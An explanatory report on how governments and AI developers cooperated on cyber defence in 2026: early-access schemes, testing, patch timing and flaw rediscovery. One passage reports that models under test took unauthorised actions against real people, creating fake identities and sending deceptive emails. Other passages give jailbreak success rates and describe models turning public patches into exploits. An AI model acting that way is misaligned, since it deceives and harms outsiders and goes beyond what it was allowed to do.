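# Government and AI developer cooperation on cyber defence and deterrence

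## What cooperation means and the argument for it

Governments and AI developers cooperate on cyber defence to try to protect computer systems and discourage attacks on them. Most of their arrangements are voluntary, and most began in 2026. AI developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers give chosen defenders early access to a model, before the public, and so most attackers, can use it. Government scientists test models before release. Agencies and companies pool reports of software flaws and decide which to repair first. They also exchange threat intelligence, which is information about who is attacking, by what methods and against whom.

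A change in what AI models can do prompted the argument for cooperation. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), contrasts that figure with most of 2025, when people reported AI-discovered flaws in single or double digits. However, Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with six large developers as members, told Congress in June that the new models continued a trend nearly two years old. The capabilities "should not have come as a surprise", he wrote in *The AI Security Landscape* (2026). He and IAPS agree that AI models now give other people skills once confined to a small number of experts.

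### From flaw to intrusion

An attack on software usually starts from somebody's mistake. A programmer forgets to limit the length of an incoming message, or an administrator leaves a database open to the internet. Specialists call such a mistake a vulnerability, or a flaw. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the repair of flaws, reproduces definitions from NIST, the US standards institute, that cover weak security procedures and internal controls as well as bad code. A flaw can go unnoticed for many years. Kertai and Castro (2026), in *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, cite a 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system whose makers put security first. The flaw let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it.

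Before a flaw can do harm, someone has to work out how to use it. The method they use is called an exploit, and writing a good one used to take a skilled person days or weeks. Attackers often need more than one flaw. In a test that IAPS describes, Mythos Preview chained four flaws to break out of a browser's sandbox, the sealed compartment where the browser runs code from websites, and then gain higher privileges on the operating system. A flaw that attackers use before it has been publicly disclosed and before a fix exists is called a zero-day, because defenders have had zero days to prepare.

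The exploit is only one part of an intrusion. Highland Council's *What you can do to combat cyber attacks*, a leaflet from a Scottish local authority, divides an attack into survey, delivery, breach and affect stages. The attacker looks for targets and weak points, gets the exploit or a malicious email to the target, gains entry, and then may copy files, spread to other machines or shut the whole system down. Many intrusions need no new flaw, because a stolen password or an old, unrepaired flaw is enough.

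Models used to fail partway through a long sequence like this. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests for this on a practice network, or cyber range, that takes 32 steps to capture. According to IAPS, Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer before Mythos, averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and completed all 32 in three of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own, though it failed on a second range that imitated industrial machinery. OpenAI was close behind. A version of its GPT-5.5 had also solved a complex AISI range by the time Meserole testified.

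### From report to repair

CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes the ideal sequence for defenders. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor, the company that makes the product. The vendor checks the report, acknowledges it and says when a patch, a software change that removes the flaw, will be ready. The finder may test the patch, and the two publish on the same day. When many products or vendors are involved, a public agency can coordinate between the finder and the vendors. In CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, the agency collects and validates reports, assesses the risk with vendors, works with them on a patch and allows affected users time to apply it. It discloses the flaw only after these steps, with an entry in the public CVE catalogue.

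Keeping the flaw secret while the vendor works on a fix is risky because someone else may find it independently. Specialists call this rediscovery, and it becomes more likely as more people use models to search the same code.

The next step is installation, which neither the finder nor the vendor controls. A patch protects only those who install it, and attackers learn from its release that there was a flaw to look for. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 spread through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. IAPS cites a survey of 150 respondents who work with operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and power lines. Only 15 per cent of organisations patched monthly or more often. Nearly half the respondents blamed a shortage of staff or expertise, and about as many feared the downtime. IAPS also reports that the average time from the disclosure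 of a flaw to its confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026, so a hospital that patches once a quarter is exposed for most of the quarter.

### What each side brings

Developers have the models, including unreleased versions, and the engineers who know how to get the best out of them. When attackers use a company's service, the company has a record of what they typed and can close their accounts, as Anthropic did with the espionage campaign it disclosed in 2025. But a company can see misuse only on its own platform. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic's account of the case, acknowledges that the company could see only the use of Claude. Nobody has a comparable view of how open-weight models are used, since anyone can download their trained parameters and run them outside the developer's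 control.

Governments bring things that no company can buy. Their intelligence services collect secret information about foreign hackers, which helps with attribution, the work of establishing who carried out an attack. They can prosecute, impose sanctions and order their own departments to repair systems. They run large public networks that need defending in any case. And they have standing relations with banks, power companies and water utilities, many of which have never dealt with an AI developer. A handful of public bodies recur throughout the subject:

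- CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is the part of the US Department of Homeland Security that protects civilian federal networks and helps the operators of essential services.
- The NSA, the National Security Agency, gathers foreign signals intelligence for the United States and helps defend military and other classified systems.
- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a unit of NIST that tests frontier models under agreements with their developers; until 2025 it was the US AI Safety Institute.
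- The NCSC, the National Cyber Security Centre, belongs to the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ and advises the public, companies and government on defence.
- The AI Security Institute is the British government's own laboratory for testing frontier models.

Some of these bodies worked together long before AI was involved. HSToday's *CISA Publishes Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* reports that CISA, the NSA and the NCSC are among the publishers of joint guidance on how software makers should receive flaw reports from outside researchers.

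### November 2025 to autumn 2026

The arrangements took shape in about a year.

- 13 November 2025: Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be Chinese and state-sponsored had used its coding tool to attack about thirty organisations.
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and, under the name Project Glasswing, gave it to selected defenders only.
- May 2026: CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, MeriTalk reported, adding them to Anthropic and OpenAI.
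- 2 June 2026: President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI innovation and security.
- 12 June 2026: the US government barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, a restriction it lifted by the end of the month.
- July 2026: the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, a national clearinghouse for software flaws.
- 4 August 2026: leading developers agreed at the White House to a voluntary and unpublished framework for government review of new models.
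- 27 August 2026: more than 100 companies and organisations published an open letter calling for a worldwide surge in cyber defence.
- 4 October 2026: Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms and infrastructure operators.
- November 2026: OpenAI gave NATO its most advanced cybersecurity AI, and NATO operators built and deployed AI agents with it in an exercise, as Tucker (2026), in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, reported.

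The June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains the fullest official description of how the American arrangements should work. In it, Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to collect reports of flaws, check and rank them, and pass them to those who can fix them. He also told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified test of cyber ability. The director of the NSA decides whether a model passes the test's threshold and so becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and may choose those partners together with officials. CISA's work includes getting defensive tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Participation is voluntary throughout, and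 under one clause the order does not authorise any licensing of AI models.

### The argument in five premises

People who favour all this seldom set out their reasoning in steps. It runs as follows.

1. Defenders can get the tools first.
2. The tools let defenders remove flaws that attackers would have used.
3. Governments and developers each have information that the other lacks and will act on.
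4. Better defence reduces the harm that attacks do, or discourages attackers from trying.
5. The cooperation does not create larger risks of its own.

Therefore the cooperation reduces the expected harm from attacks, even after accounting for the risks it creates.

The first two premises are linked, because early access is worth little unless repair follows. The third describes a separate way to improve defence, which could succeed where early access failed, because a timely warning about an attacker helps even a defender who has no special model. The fourth is that better defence reduces harm. Under the fifth, cooperation may carry real risks and still be worthwhile, provided they are smaller than the harm it prevents. The conclusion is also a comparison, so neither a fall nor a rise in attacks can settle whether it is true unless one can say what would have happened without cooperation.

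Supporters put most weight on the first premise. The August letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, describes a "defenders' window", a limited period in which AI helps to repair old weaknesses before AI-enabled attacks become widespread. Otto (2026), *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense*, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Visa and the security firm CrowdStrike among the signatories. People disagree about how long the window will last. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* says restricting a model "only buys time", since other companies will build the same abilities. At least one group got into Mythos without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors. In spring 2026 IAPS estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones. Meserole, a supporter, adds that rivals can shorten the gap by adversarial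 distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one against its owner's terms. The copy gains the abilities but not the safeguards. The premise therefore depends on whether defenders can finish enough repairs in the months they have, and on which defenders get the model. IAPS noted that Glasswing at its launch appeared to leave out the big makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens and Rockwell.

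The second premise concerns only flaws "that attackers would have used". According to Just Security, attackers have historically exploited only 5 or 6 per cent of discovered flaws. If that share held, a defender who repaired a thousand flaws could prevent the use of fifty or sixty. But attackers ignored most flaws partly because exploits took so much expert labour, and the new models sharply reduce that labour, so the share may rise. A more serious doubt is whether repairs can keep pace with discovery. IAPS argues that a doubling or tripling in the discovery of catastrophic flaws, which are easy to exploit and affect millions of systems, would overwhelm a repair system already under strain. Faster discovery would then leave a longer list of known but unrepaired flaws. Meserole replies that models can also rank flaws, write patches and test them. IAPS would prefer to put the effort into writing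 safer software in the first place, because one correction by the maker spares thousands of users from having to act.

On information, the third premise, there is less disagreement about the principle than about how to put it into practice. Kertai and Castro, who write for a technology policy think tank, want shared "pipelines" that give agencies early warning of new attack techniques, and joint environments where agencies and developers test models against realistic attacks. Meserole would rather strengthen existing channels than build new ones. He asks for clear guidance on what companies may tell one another under antitrust and export law, and on whether secrets they give an agency could later become public. He also warns that too many reports can obscure the few that call for action. The premise requires that the recipient will act, and the American government's organisation raises questions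 about whether it will. CISA has the closest ties to the operators of essential services, yet Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, found that it was missing from the October task force.

Under the fourth premise, harm can fall because fewer attacks succeed or because those that succeed do less damage, and either would be enough. The second depends on cyber resilience, the ability to keep working, limit the damage and recover. Attackers can also be deterred from trying. Deterrence by denial makes an attack unlikely to succeed or not worthwhile, while deterrence by punishment threatens to make the attacker suffer afterwards. The August letter has elements of both, asking governments to coordinate recovery and to "impose costs on attackers". But attackers choose their targets, so if a bank improves its defences, they may attack a nearby clinic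 instead, and total harm would barely fall. Meserole observes that small water, energy and health operators were often not worth a skilled attacker's effort, and that automation is likely to change this.

There are several objections to the fifth premise. Thieves would want to steal a model that finds flaws for defenders, or a central store of unpatched flaws. The state could also use such a model for more than defence. The NSA collects intelligence as well as defending networks, and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in August, in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, that one of its senior officials wants access to "all" AI models. Testing has also gone wrong. During AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July, models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails, according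 to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards.

### Supporters and doubters

The loudest supporters have a stake in the outcome. The signatories of the August letter ask for public money to spread AI models and security products, and many of them sell such tools. They may still be right about the danger, which they are well placed to see. The White House also has reasons beyond defence for supporting the arrangements. At the Gold Eagle launch, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, spoke of "cementing American AI dominance". In October he urged closer work with industry and warned against overregulation, as Starks (2026) reported in *National cyber director*. Kertai and Castro make the most specific funding proposal, a one-time federal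 fund of $500 million, in matching credits, for finding and fixing flaws in critical or widely used systems.

Few of the doubters want governments and developers to work separately. IAPS calls for a second Glasswing devoted to industrial systems and for public funding of open-source repair, which would mean more cooperation than exists now. Just Security calls Glasswing a promising start but complains that it leaves too much to the judgement of individual companies. The article adds that European allies had almost no access to Mythos and resented a private American firm making decisions that affected their security.

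A separate group objects to the terms of cooperation, above all to the secrecy of the August framework. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, pointed out that only the participating companies would know the details. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy nonprofit, said in Nolan's article that a rulebook for protecting the public "doesn't work" if only tech companies know what is in it. Smaller developers told Nolan they feared that customers would move towards "government-approved" models from the largest firms. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill to regulate frontier AI, wants a civilian agency in charge instead of the national security apparatus. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, sees the closed meetings as a "de facto licensing regime", which the executive order had disclaimed two months earlier.

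## Giving defenders access before attackers

After training a model, a developer can give chosen defenders access before anyone else. It has three other options. It can withhold the model, which keeps it from attackers but does not help defenders, while rivals continue building their own. It can release the model to everyone with safeguards, training it to refuse harmful requests and monitoring accounts for misuse. Or it can publish the model's weights (its trained parameters). Anyone can then run the model privately and remove its refusals, and the developer cannot recall it.

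Companies combine these options. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong hacking skills. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai let vetted security partners evaluate the model for two weeks before publishing the weights. This gave the partners early access, but two weeks is too short for an organisation that installs patches once a month.

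Safeguards on AI models also hinder defenders, because a request to test a flaw looks much the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used an older Z.ai model to investigate a break-in after American models refused to help. Early-access schemes therefore tend to give chosen defenders models that refuse fewer requests, as well as earlier access.

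### Project Glasswing

Anthropic chose the members of its scheme itself. *Project Glasswing* (2026), its launch announcement of 7 April, listed eleven partners: the technology companies Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Apple; the chip and network suppliers NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Mythos Preview. Members use it to find and fix flaws in their own code and in open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which members would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days.

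Some partners began using the model before the launch date. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) dates their first use to March.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that each had to meet security requirements before joining, and that the new group covered power, water, healthcare and communications, which the first group had barely covered. By then the original members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches installed. In October it moved the members into a wider Cyber Verification Program, where security teams apply for one of three levels of access.

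### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI followed within weeks and let defenders apply from the start. It released one version of its model widely with strong safeguards and limited a more permissive one, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to people who passed vetting for its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* reports that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial ones. The company demonstrated the model to about 50 federal cyber defenders and began briefing the other members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, argued that having two versions would let more organisations, such as local water utilities, use advanced tools. Taking applications can add users faster than picking them by hand, but it relies more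 heavily on vetting.

GPT-5.5-Cyber came next. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level in its safety rules. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI chose to release Astra with safeguards and set stricter limits for accounts it judged to be higher risk.

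### Section 3 of the executive order

In section 3 of Executive Order 14409, President Trump gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme in which a model undergoes a classified test, the government gets access for up to 30 days, and the developer then releases it to trusted partners whom officials help choose. A developer can ask whether a model counts as a covered frontier model while still working on it. The NSA's director decides, but must first consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. Officials who get access are subject to rules on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property.

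Earlier drafts of the order reportedly gave the government 90 days instead of 30. The law firm A&O Shearman calls the cut the most significant change in the final version in *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. It also notes that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners. A hospital group seeking that status has no published standard to meet, and outsiders cannot check whether officials and developers picked the defenders with the greatest need or the ones they already knew.

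### What government adds

A company can give defenders early access on its own, as Anthropic did when it launched Glasswing eight weeks before Trump signed the order. But a government can do several things that Anthropic could not.

A government can test the model without having a stake in selling it. AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States both tested Mythos Preview, so nobody has to rely on Anthropic's own account of what it can do. Governments can also build harder tests by drawing on what their agencies know about real attacks. Britain's NCSC helped review the security design of AISI's newest practice network, and a classified American test can include methods that no agency would publish.

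Officials also know more about which systems a country cannot do without. Sasha Baker, who runs national security policy at OpenAI, told the federal defenders that the company hoped departments would help it prioritize the most crucial uses. Government can also give orders, whereas Anthropic can offer a department a model but cannot make the department scan its systems or install the patches. In section 2 of the order, Trump told CISA to issue binding directives to civilian agencies. CISA is also to help hospitals, banks and utilities get tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate".

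These additions are worth having only if officials use them. The 30 days of exclusive government access also delay other defenders' access to the model.

### How far attackers lag

The usual measure of a head start is how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. People can use closed models only through the developer's service, while attackers can run open-weight models without any company monitoring them.

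AISI tests AI models' hacking ability on The Last Ones, a 32-step practice network of about 20 machines. It estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to take over the network. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, in April. The Korean outlet Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 then succeeded in two of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, up from three, and also broke into the industrial network that the first version had failed to breach.

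In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 shortly before its developer, the Beijing company Moonshot AI, released the weights. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed the network once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 steps, so on this test Kimi K3 was about five months behind. It did worse at writing exploits. Given 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code inside Chrome, the leading models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

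Both tests make attackers look more capable than they are. The Last Ones has a planted route to the end, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) adds that the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the scores show what those models can do, rather than what an ordinary customer could make them do.

Estimates of the lag based on wider sets of tests agree fairly well. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The low figure comes from short, separate tasks and the high one from long attacks on practice networks. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. In October the research group Epoch AI combined several cyber benchmarks into one index. Barry's *Open-weight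 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on that index.

The newest result, from December, falls in the same range. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's latest model, whose weights came out in November, with an Anthropic model from June. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reported that Kimi succeeded in three of ten attempts on a small company network and Mythos 5 in two. Ten attempts are too few to rank two models with such close results, but they do show that an attacker could now download a model of similar ability. Each successful attack cost about $42.

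Neither model could break into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, which has stronger defences and no planted route. A week earlier, AISI had announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost as $168 and its median time as 15.4 hours. The conditions were easier than in a real company. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, the NCSC expects open-weight models to reach today's closed frontier in 2027.

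Even if the lag between defenders' and attackers' access stays the same in months, defenders' lead in ability can grow. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber ability was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. With a six-month lag, defenders' models are about 1.7 times as capable as attackers' at the slower rate and 2.4 times as capable at the faster one. Faster growth also means that the models attackers get six months later are more capable.

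### The head-start arithmetic

Let the head start be the time between the day the first defenders get a model and the day attackers can use one as good. Defenders close a flaw in time if

waiting for access + finding + fixing + installing < head start.

Defenders' head start with Mythos Preview began on 7 April and lasted between 20 and 30 weeks, depending on whether GLM-5.3 counts as a comparable model. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, about 20 weeks after the launch of Glasswing. In September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) said that comparable models "have now arrived", and named GLM-5.3. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a reason to stress the danger of a free rival. Barry's estimate, counted back from August, puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of January or February, slightly below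 Mythos Preview. But Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos Preview's successor, so attackers had caught up by early November, about week 30, even if GLM-5.3 is not counted.

To estimate how long defenders need, suppose that a software maker takes four weeks to find and confirm a flaw, and six more to write, test and release the patch. Makers work faster than that in an emergency. Mosk cites research in which flaws already under attack stayed unpatched for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34. Suppose too that some customers install patches monthly and others quarterly, and that the patch comes out just after each group's latest round. The table counts weeks from 7 April.

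| Software maker gets the model | Patch released | Monthly customers protected | Quarterly customers protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April (week 0) | week 10 | week 14 | week 23 |
| 2 June (week 8) | week 18 | week 22 | week 31 |

With a head start of 20 weeks, only the first makers' customers who install updates monthly are safe in time. With 30 weeks, all customers are safe in time except those who install updates quarterly and whose makers joined in June. They miss by a week. A hospital's safety can therefore depend as much on its maintenance schedule as on which companies Anthropic chose in April. If the model was otherwise ready for release, a 30-day period of exclusive government access would add about four weeks to every figure in the table. Thirty days is a quarter of a four-month lag and a seventh of a seven-month one.

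When a software maker publishes a fix, an attacker can compare the old code with the new, see what changed and work back to the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, using GLM-5.3 on Firefox, a browser whose code is public. They gave the model fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had published but not yet shipped to users. The model built working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 each once the test environment was ready. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the visitor's computer.

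The same method failed against Chrome after similar spending, and the attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since repaired. Even so, installing a patch late is now riskier. Before the summer, a customer who was slow to install a patch was at risk mainly from skilled attackers. Since then, anyone with $1,000 and a downloaded model may be able to turn a public fix into an attack within two days. Customers avoid this risk if they install the patch during the head start. After that, attackers can use the patch to find the flaw and exploit it on systems that are still unpatched.

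Planning is harder because developers misjudge how long defenders' head start will last. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models in Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months. It later reported that the first open-weight model in that class was available in less than three months.

### How misuse and theft shorten the head start

An attacker may not have to wait for an open-weight model. GPT-5.5 was released publicly, with safeguards, within weeks of Glasswing's launch. How close it came to Mythos Preview depends on the test. On AISI's hardest set of short tasks, it scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview, at 71.4 per cent against 68.6. On the exploit-writing test also used to evaluate Kimi K3, Mosk reports that GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 against Mythos Preview's 57.2. Epoch AI notes sceptics' objection that Anthropic may have exaggerated the need for restriction, since a public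 model was about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of tests and no catastrophe followed.

The objection has some force against the claim that only withholding Mythos prevented disaster. It is weaker against early access, because the scores describe GPT-5.5 with its safeguards off, while the public had it with them on. Those safeguards may have helped prevent disaster, but safeguards are far from complete. In September, OpenAI reported that in its own tests of tricks for getting round them, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol only 59 per cent. An attacker can keep trying, at the risk of losing the account. GLM-5.3 has less protection to get round, and simple techniques worked between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in the tests by Fasano and colleagues.

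Theft can also end a head start early, and adding members to a scheme makes it more likely. Suppose each member has a 1 per cent chance of letting an intruder use its access during the head start, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* members does so is 1 − 0.99*ⁿ*. That is 39 per cent for Glasswing's 50 original members and 87 per cent for the 200 it had after June. The 1 per cent is invented, but the risk would also rise with membership at any similar figure. One group got into Mythos through a vendor in the scheme's first weeks. A developer can cut off a stolen login once it notices the intruder, so the loss may last only days. If someone copies the model's weights, the head start ends permanently, at least against that thief.

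### NSA first, CISA later

The American government was slow to give its own civilian defenders access to Mythos Preview. In April the NSA was already using the model, even though the Pentagon, which oversees it, had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over safeguards. CAISI was reportedly testing the model too, but CISA had only received a briefing. Axios' *Scoop*, which relied on two unnamed sources, could not establish whether turmoil at CISA was part of the reason. The agency had lost more than a third of its staff, and its acting director, Nick Andersen, had just told lawmakers that its resources were "more limited than I would like".

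CISA got full access around 10 June, nine weeks after the launch. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* reports that, according to a US official, the Office of the National Cyber Director had not yet set parameters for using the model. Federal technology officials had also complained privately that the office had not briefed them properly. By the earlier arithmetic, CISA spent 30 to 45 per cent of the head start waiting for access, and the head start kept shrinking while it waited for instructions.

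It is hard to say how much harm the delay did. CISA does not write the software that most agencies and utilities run, and Microsoft and Cisco could repair their products without CISA's help. But banks and power companies look to CISA to tell them which threats to deal with first, and during those weeks it had to advise them about a model it could not try. The order that Trump signed in June does not prevent another delay. CISA helps to design the scheme, but the NSA's director decides which models it covers, and the order does not guarantee that CISA's defenders get a model on the same day as the NSA.

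Who most needs early access depends on the kind of flaw. For a mistake in a widely used product, the maker needs it most, since one repair protects every customer who installs it. On that reasoning, Anthropic was right to begin with companies like Apple and Microsoft, and a rural clinic needs their patches more than it needs Mythos. But Mosk points out that this choice left out independent researchers, who look for such mistakes in other companies' products and report them for a fee. About 7,200 outside people and teams received credit for at least one flaw in 2024.

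Software makers can't fix flaws in an organisation's own set-up, such as a database that a water company has left open to the internet. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that the AI-run attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses of this kind: unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. Each organisation needs someone to look for them, with either a frontier model or older tools. In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. At the time, about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview.

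## Finding and fixing software flaws with AI

Fixing a software flaw prevents an attack only if an attacker would otherwise have found and exploited it. The value of a model that finds flaws for defenders therefore depends on how often attackers would have found the same flaws.

Suppose defenders use a model to find and fix 1,000 flaws. The repairs deny attackers 50 flaws if attackers would have found 5 per cent of them, and 500 if they would have found 50 per cent. But a published patch draws attention to the flaw it fixes, so people who are slow to install it become easier to attack, even through flaws that attackers would otherwise have missed. If attackers would have found few enough of the flaws themselves, finding and fixing them could do more harm than good.

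### Whether the supply of flaws runs down

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, made this case in 2004. He compared reporting a flaw with keeping quiet about it. If the finder reports it, the vendor publishes a patch, and attackers break into machines whose owners have not installed it. Call the cost of those attacks *public damage*. If the finder keeps quiet and nobody else ever finds the flaw, there is no cost at all. But an attacker who does find it can use it in secret until somebody notices. That adds *secret damage*, and the public damage follows anyway. Reporting is the better choice only if

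chance of rediscovery × (secret damage + public damage) > public damage.

If a flaw has a 5 per cent chance of rediscovery, reporting it is worthwhile only if the secret damage would be more than 19 times the public damage. At 50 per cent, the secret damage only has to be larger than the public damage. Rescorla made the case for reporting stronger by assuming that every later finder would be an attacker.

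Rescorla then tried to estimate the chance of rediscovery. If a program contains a limited number of flaws and people keep fixing them, discoveries should slow down. If discoveries continue at a steady rate, the supply may be so large that a second person is very unlikely to find any particular flaw. He took 1,391 flaws from a public database, worked out when each had entered the software, and looked for a slowdown. Of the flaws introduced from 1997 to 2000, only those from 1999 showed a clear one. Even on the reading of the data most favourable to bug hunters, people took about two and a half years to find half the flaws. It was also possible that the supply was not shrinking at all.

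However, even a slow decline in the supply of flaws weakens the case against fixing them. If attackers will eventually find every flaw, keeping quiet only postpones the damage. Rescorla discounted later damage by 3 to 12 per cent a year, which reduced the expected damage from silence to between 89 and 66 per cent of its undiscounted value. On those figures, reporting a flaw is better once the damage from secret attacks exceeds 12 per cent of the damage that follows disclosure at the low discount rate, or 52 per cent at the high one. The argument against fixing flaws therefore holds only if the supply is close to inexhaustible.

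In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment replied in 2005 that Rescorla's database was unsuitable because it gave only rough dates, left out many flaws and took no account of how hard people were looking for them. Ozment dated the flaws in the OpenBSD operating system more carefully, and the two statistical models that fitted his data both indicated that the supply of flaws was shrinking. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter then followed OpenBSD through 15 versions and seven and a half years and found strong statistical evidence of a decrease, although it began later and was slower than Ozment had first estimated. Of the reported flaws, 62 per cent had been present since the first version studied.

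In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox. Both became less vulnerable, largely, it seems, because developers removed old mistakes. Their new code was not necessarily more secure than before.

So the number of undiscovered flaws does fall, at least in software whose makers maintain it. But the 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found was also in OpenBSD, where people had searched the code for decades and were finding fewer and fewer flaws. A slowdown in discoveries can mean that few flaws are left, or that people have found most of the ones they are able to find, in which case a model with different abilities can find more.

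### How often two people find the same flaw

Other researchers counted rediscoveries directly. Ozment found that Microsoft credited more than one finder for just under 8 per cent of the flaws in its security bulletins from 2002 to 2004.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) analysed data that the RAND Corporation had obtained on more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. Over half were still unknown to the public. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in a private collection like this. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before its flaw became public. About a quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

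*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found a higher rate of rediscovery among 2,679 serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Of these flaws, 12.7 per cent had been reported by at least two independent finders. The rate ranged from 3.5 per cent for OpenSSL to 21.9 per cent for Android. In Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. The best-known case, the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until Google and a Finnish company found it within days of each other in 2014.

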